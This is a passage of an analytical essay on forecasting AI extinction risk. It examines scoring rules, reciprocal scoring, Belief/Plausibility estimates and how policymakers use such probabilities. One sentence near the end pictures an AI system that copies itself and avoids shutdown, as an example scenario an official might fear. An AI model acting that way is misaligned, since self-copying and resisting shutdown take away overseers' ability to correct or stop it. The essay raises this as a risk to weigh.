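Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing laws on such forecasts, though not to using them in academic work or a company's private planning. They argue that a government that stops companies from publishing their AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited, and that in a democracy it owes those people a reason they could not reasonably reject. In their view, a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such a reason.

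### Two replies

An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For instance, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, without saying by how much.

The employee also argued that numbers show where people disagree. In one example, one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance, and their estimate of the catastrophe risk rises to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, and their estimate rises only to 10.2%.

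The first set of numbers is impossible. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the overall risk is at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. The attack could raise the risk to one in 10,000 at most. But the mistake tends to support the employee's case, because nobody could have found it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "quite possible".

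Another of the employee's examples is a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The site's combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while well-known publications were still running articles that said Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting unusual events but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because Russia had invaded Ukraine before, troops were visibly gathering, and everyone learned the answer within three months.

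Several readers of the essay raised a different objection, that if nobody can show the risk is 10%, nobody can show it is negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor list many reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that worried people tend to join the field. They mention in a footnote that forecasters also have reasons to underestimate it, but they leave these out because they think the people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof.

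That is a reasonable political principle, and someone who thinks the risk is high could accept it, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. The claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class, theory or track record to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if one must trust somebody, it should be forecasting specialists rather than AI experts. But results from the 2022 tournament have since shown that the two groups were about equally accurate, with the experts ahead on AI.

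### How many questions would expose an overestimate

Suppose one forecaster gives AI extinction a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay that track records can't settle who is right, because no scoring rule adequately penalizes forecasters who overestimate tiny risks. They call such errors "simply empirically undetectable".

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G also knows it but never states a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better average logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score.

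Their footnote shows how they got there, and anyone can redo the calculation. Write p for an event's true probability and ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The two forecasters differ only when p is below ε, which is one question in a hundred. On such a question, G's expected logarithmic score is worse than F's by

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

This averages about ε²/4, or 0.000025, over all questions, including the 99% on which they agree. The gap in Brier scores is (ε − p)², which averages ε³/3, or 0.00000033.

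Luck easily hides gaps this small. For F to be ahead 95% of the time, the total gap must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference in their total scores. The number of questions needed is therefore

N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference on one question) / (average gap)²

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions. A single logarithmic score then has a variance of 0.25, mostly because events with middling probabilities could have gone either way. Luck affects F's and G's scores independently, so the variance of the difference is 0.5. This gives N = 2.71 × 0.5 / 0.000025², or about 2 billion. The same steps with the Brier score give about 2 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted only the order of magnitude and left out the constants, so on their own assumption N is even larger than they say.

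But forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. When F and G both say 60%, they get the same score whatever happens, so only the questions below 1% add noise to the comparison. The variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about ε²/4, or 0.000025, so N = 2.71 × 0.000025 / 0.000025², which is about 108,000. Nearly all of those questions still don't help to distinguish F from G. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities under 1%, they would need about 1,080 questions.

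| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap per question, over all questions | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions needed if each forecaster answers different ones | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Questions needed if both answer the same ones | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same, if every true probability is under 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

These figures use the normal distribution (the bell curve), as the footnote does. This approximation understates the number of questions needed when only a handful of events happen, and a more exact calculation raises the 1,080 to about 1,400. A number of this size is enough because, over 1,000 such questions, G's forecasts of 1% imply ten events, but only about five will happen.

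Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Ruling out forecasts of one in 10,000 in the same way would take about 30,000 events.

Psychologists have detected this bias. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 100%. To show one way this could happen, titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. The man thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. Geologists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700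 times too high.

So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could detect the error, but detecting it would be very hard in practice. The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, and the Good Judgment Project's data covered only 380. The questions must also be independent, and 1,000 questions about the effects of one financial crisis would be closer to a single question. Researchers could probably run this test on AI forecasters first.

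Even a forecaster who passed such a test might be no better at estimating the risk of extinction, because they could have learned to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk by studying bank failures and earthquakes, which have good base rates. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about aliens still applies. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had no detectable link with beliefs about catastrophe.

If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the best answer under either scoring rule is the arithmetic mean, 0.505%. This looks high on a scale of orders of magnitude, but it is the correct forecast. The essay is therefore not quite right to claim that an unsure forecaster will sensibly choose the high end of their range because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken 0%.

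### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

A forecaster can't collect a prize after human extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking an employee how likely the company is to go bankrupt next quarter and paying for accuracy afterwards. The employee gets the money only if the company survives, so they earn the most by answering zero, whatever they believe.

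In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to pay forecasters before the outcome is known. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to match its answer is to do the same.

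The method's weakness is that forecasters earn the prize for any answer they share. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, only agreement on 500 million is stable.

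Their mathematical model also shows when people will answer honestly. Suppose a forecaster gives a weight a to being right and a weight b to matching the others, and loses the squared distance from each. The best answer is

(a × own estimate + b × expected answer of the others) / (a + b)

The model assumes that each forecaster's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about what the others will say, so they report what they believe. That assumption is doubtful for AI risk because people know that others disagree with them. Someone who believes the risk is 10%, expects the other group to say 2% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth would answer (10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4%.

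Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten things for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery that ignored accuracy.

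Median error was −0.53 for those scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored against the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The scale measures error relative to the control group's average, and lower is better. On a second measure, which covered people's whole range of answers, not just their central estimate, scoring against outcomes worked slightly but significantly better.

This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder. But Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they probably expected to be close to the truth, rather than those of people like themselves. Two groups of equally uncertain experts on AI extinction would have no such panel to predict. Lehmann also describes an experiment with a related method in which players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people who received a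 flat fee told the truth more often.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen or so experienced forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. They ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

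The 2022 tournament used this kind of scoring, and its published medians create a further problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a forecaster in a future tournament could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, since the other group will probably do the same. Estimates would then converge without new evidence. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a similar incentive on ordinary forecasting sites, where some scoring systems reward people for copying the displayed community forecast.

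The same thing can happen without prizes. titotal imagines a prominent researcher who reports a 5% risk from a new technology. Others read the report and choose estimates near 5%, which soon becomes the moderate position. If the researcher had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of the 2022 tournament, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human survival, but they accept that it may improve forecasts only for the next one to five years. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this type and thinks the evidence is too weak to recommend any of them yet.

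### Belief and Plausibility

Asking for a single number may cause some of the trouble. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. One face definitely has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. The three unseen faces might also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to state a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes entirely from the unseen faces.

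For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
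| Expert who knows everything relevant | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows almost nothing | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

A minister can't tell from an estimate of "25%" how much the expert who gave it knows. One expert might understand the situation and think the outcome depends on chance, while another might have little evidence, a quarter of which points towards catastrophe.

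Lohn also applies the method to the debate between worried experts and sceptics, whose original estimates of 25% and 0.1% differed by a factor of 250. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then have had a lot of evidence against catastrophe (N = 0.4995) and the worried group hardly any (N = 0.0015), so they would have disagreed about the evidence against catastrophe, not the evidence for it. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked either group for these values.

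The formula for probability is the least convincing part. The second expert's 25% depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers, and if N were 0.001 instead of 0.003, the probability would be 50%. The formula also ignores the unknown part. Dividing that part equally between "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would give the second expert a probability of 49.9% and the die 42%. Few people would accept that a danger they know nothing about has a 50% chance of happening, but to give any other probability, they need some prior idea of how common such dangers are.

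Combining experts' estimates raises similar difficulties. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If both assign it to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He also accepts that the new numbers are as much an attempt to "quantify the unknowable" as the old ones.

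A Bayesian, who treats probability as a degree of confidence, would add that a decision still needs one number. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the die shows a star. Your Belief is 17% and your Plausibility is 67%, but you must either buy the ticket or refuse it. If you only want to maximise your expected winnings, buying it means acting as if the probability of a star were above 40%, and refusing means acting as if it were below. A government weighing an expensive safety law is in the same position, whether or not it writes down a probability.

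Research on scoring supports this. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh and colleagues (2025) study forecasters who give a set of probabilities instead of one. Earlier work had shown that no fixed scoring rule can make them report such a set honestly. Singh and colleagues show how to get honest reports, but the decision-maker must first tell the forecasters the rule for turning a set into a choice, such as preparing for the worst case.

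Lohn's extra questions are still useful, because a single number doesn't show whether waiting for more information is worthwhile. You would pay something to see the three hidden faces before buying the ticket. The expert with no ignorance has nothing left to look up, but the expert with 99.6% ignorance might change their answer completely after a year of research.

### Ranking risks, setting policy and starting a discussion

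How accurate a probability has to be depends on how it is used. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, distinguish predicting a catastrophe, prioritising between risks and coordinating people's efforts. Prediction needs an accurate figure, because a cost-benefit analysis multiplies by it. To prioritise, people only need to rank the risks correctly. For coordination, it may be enough that everyone accepts the same upper or lower limit, even an extreme one.

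A probability estimate can be far off and still rank two risks correctly. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate that an asteroid capable of causing human extinction has a one in 10 million chance of hitting the Earth each year, or about 1 in 130,000 between 2022 and 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 is nearly 500 times higher. Even if it were 100 times too high, AI would still rank above asteroids. But AI would rank below them if the estimate were too high by nearly a millionfold, which is how much question format changed the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey. No one could use such rough figures to rank AI against engineered viruses, because the estimates for those two risks are much closer.

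Setting policy is more demanding, although how much more depends on the cost. Imagine two safety policies, each of which would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. One costs $1 billion and the other $1 trillion. The table shows the cost per life saved on average, if one counts only the 8 billion people alive today:

| Risk of extinction | Lives saved on average | $1 billion policy | $1 trillion policy |
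| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 million | $125 | $125,000 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $12,500 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 800 | $1.25 million | $1.25 billion |

American regulators often value preventing a death at around $10 million. By that standard, the cheap policy is worth its cost in every row, so the government doesn't need to know which row is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this sort of policy, which helps even if the risk is very small. The expensive policy is easily worth its cost at 1%, doubtful at 0.01% and far too expensive at one in a million. A government that rejects it because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were at the lower end.

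The table also assumes that someone knows how much each policy would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from p(doom). One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. One can at least calculate the asteroid risk if nobody did anything, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell.

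Policymakers can also misread a wide range that reflects experts' uncertainty. Rowe and Beard mention a study that estimated the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. They think the high upper limit is itself a reason to pay attention, but some people conclude from such a wide range that the experts know too little to be worth listening to.

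Precision matters least when an estimate is only meant to start a discussion, but even then numbers don't always help. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would have called her an optimist only if her figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

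Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to begin. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios* about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s, measured in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast may have been accurate, but Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer, because they had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles.

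Unlike a percentage, a scenario describes how something could happen. Two officials may both put the risk from AI at 10% while one pictures a terrorist with an engineered virus and the other pictures an AI system that copies itself and avoids shutdown. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against the virus but do little about the AI system.
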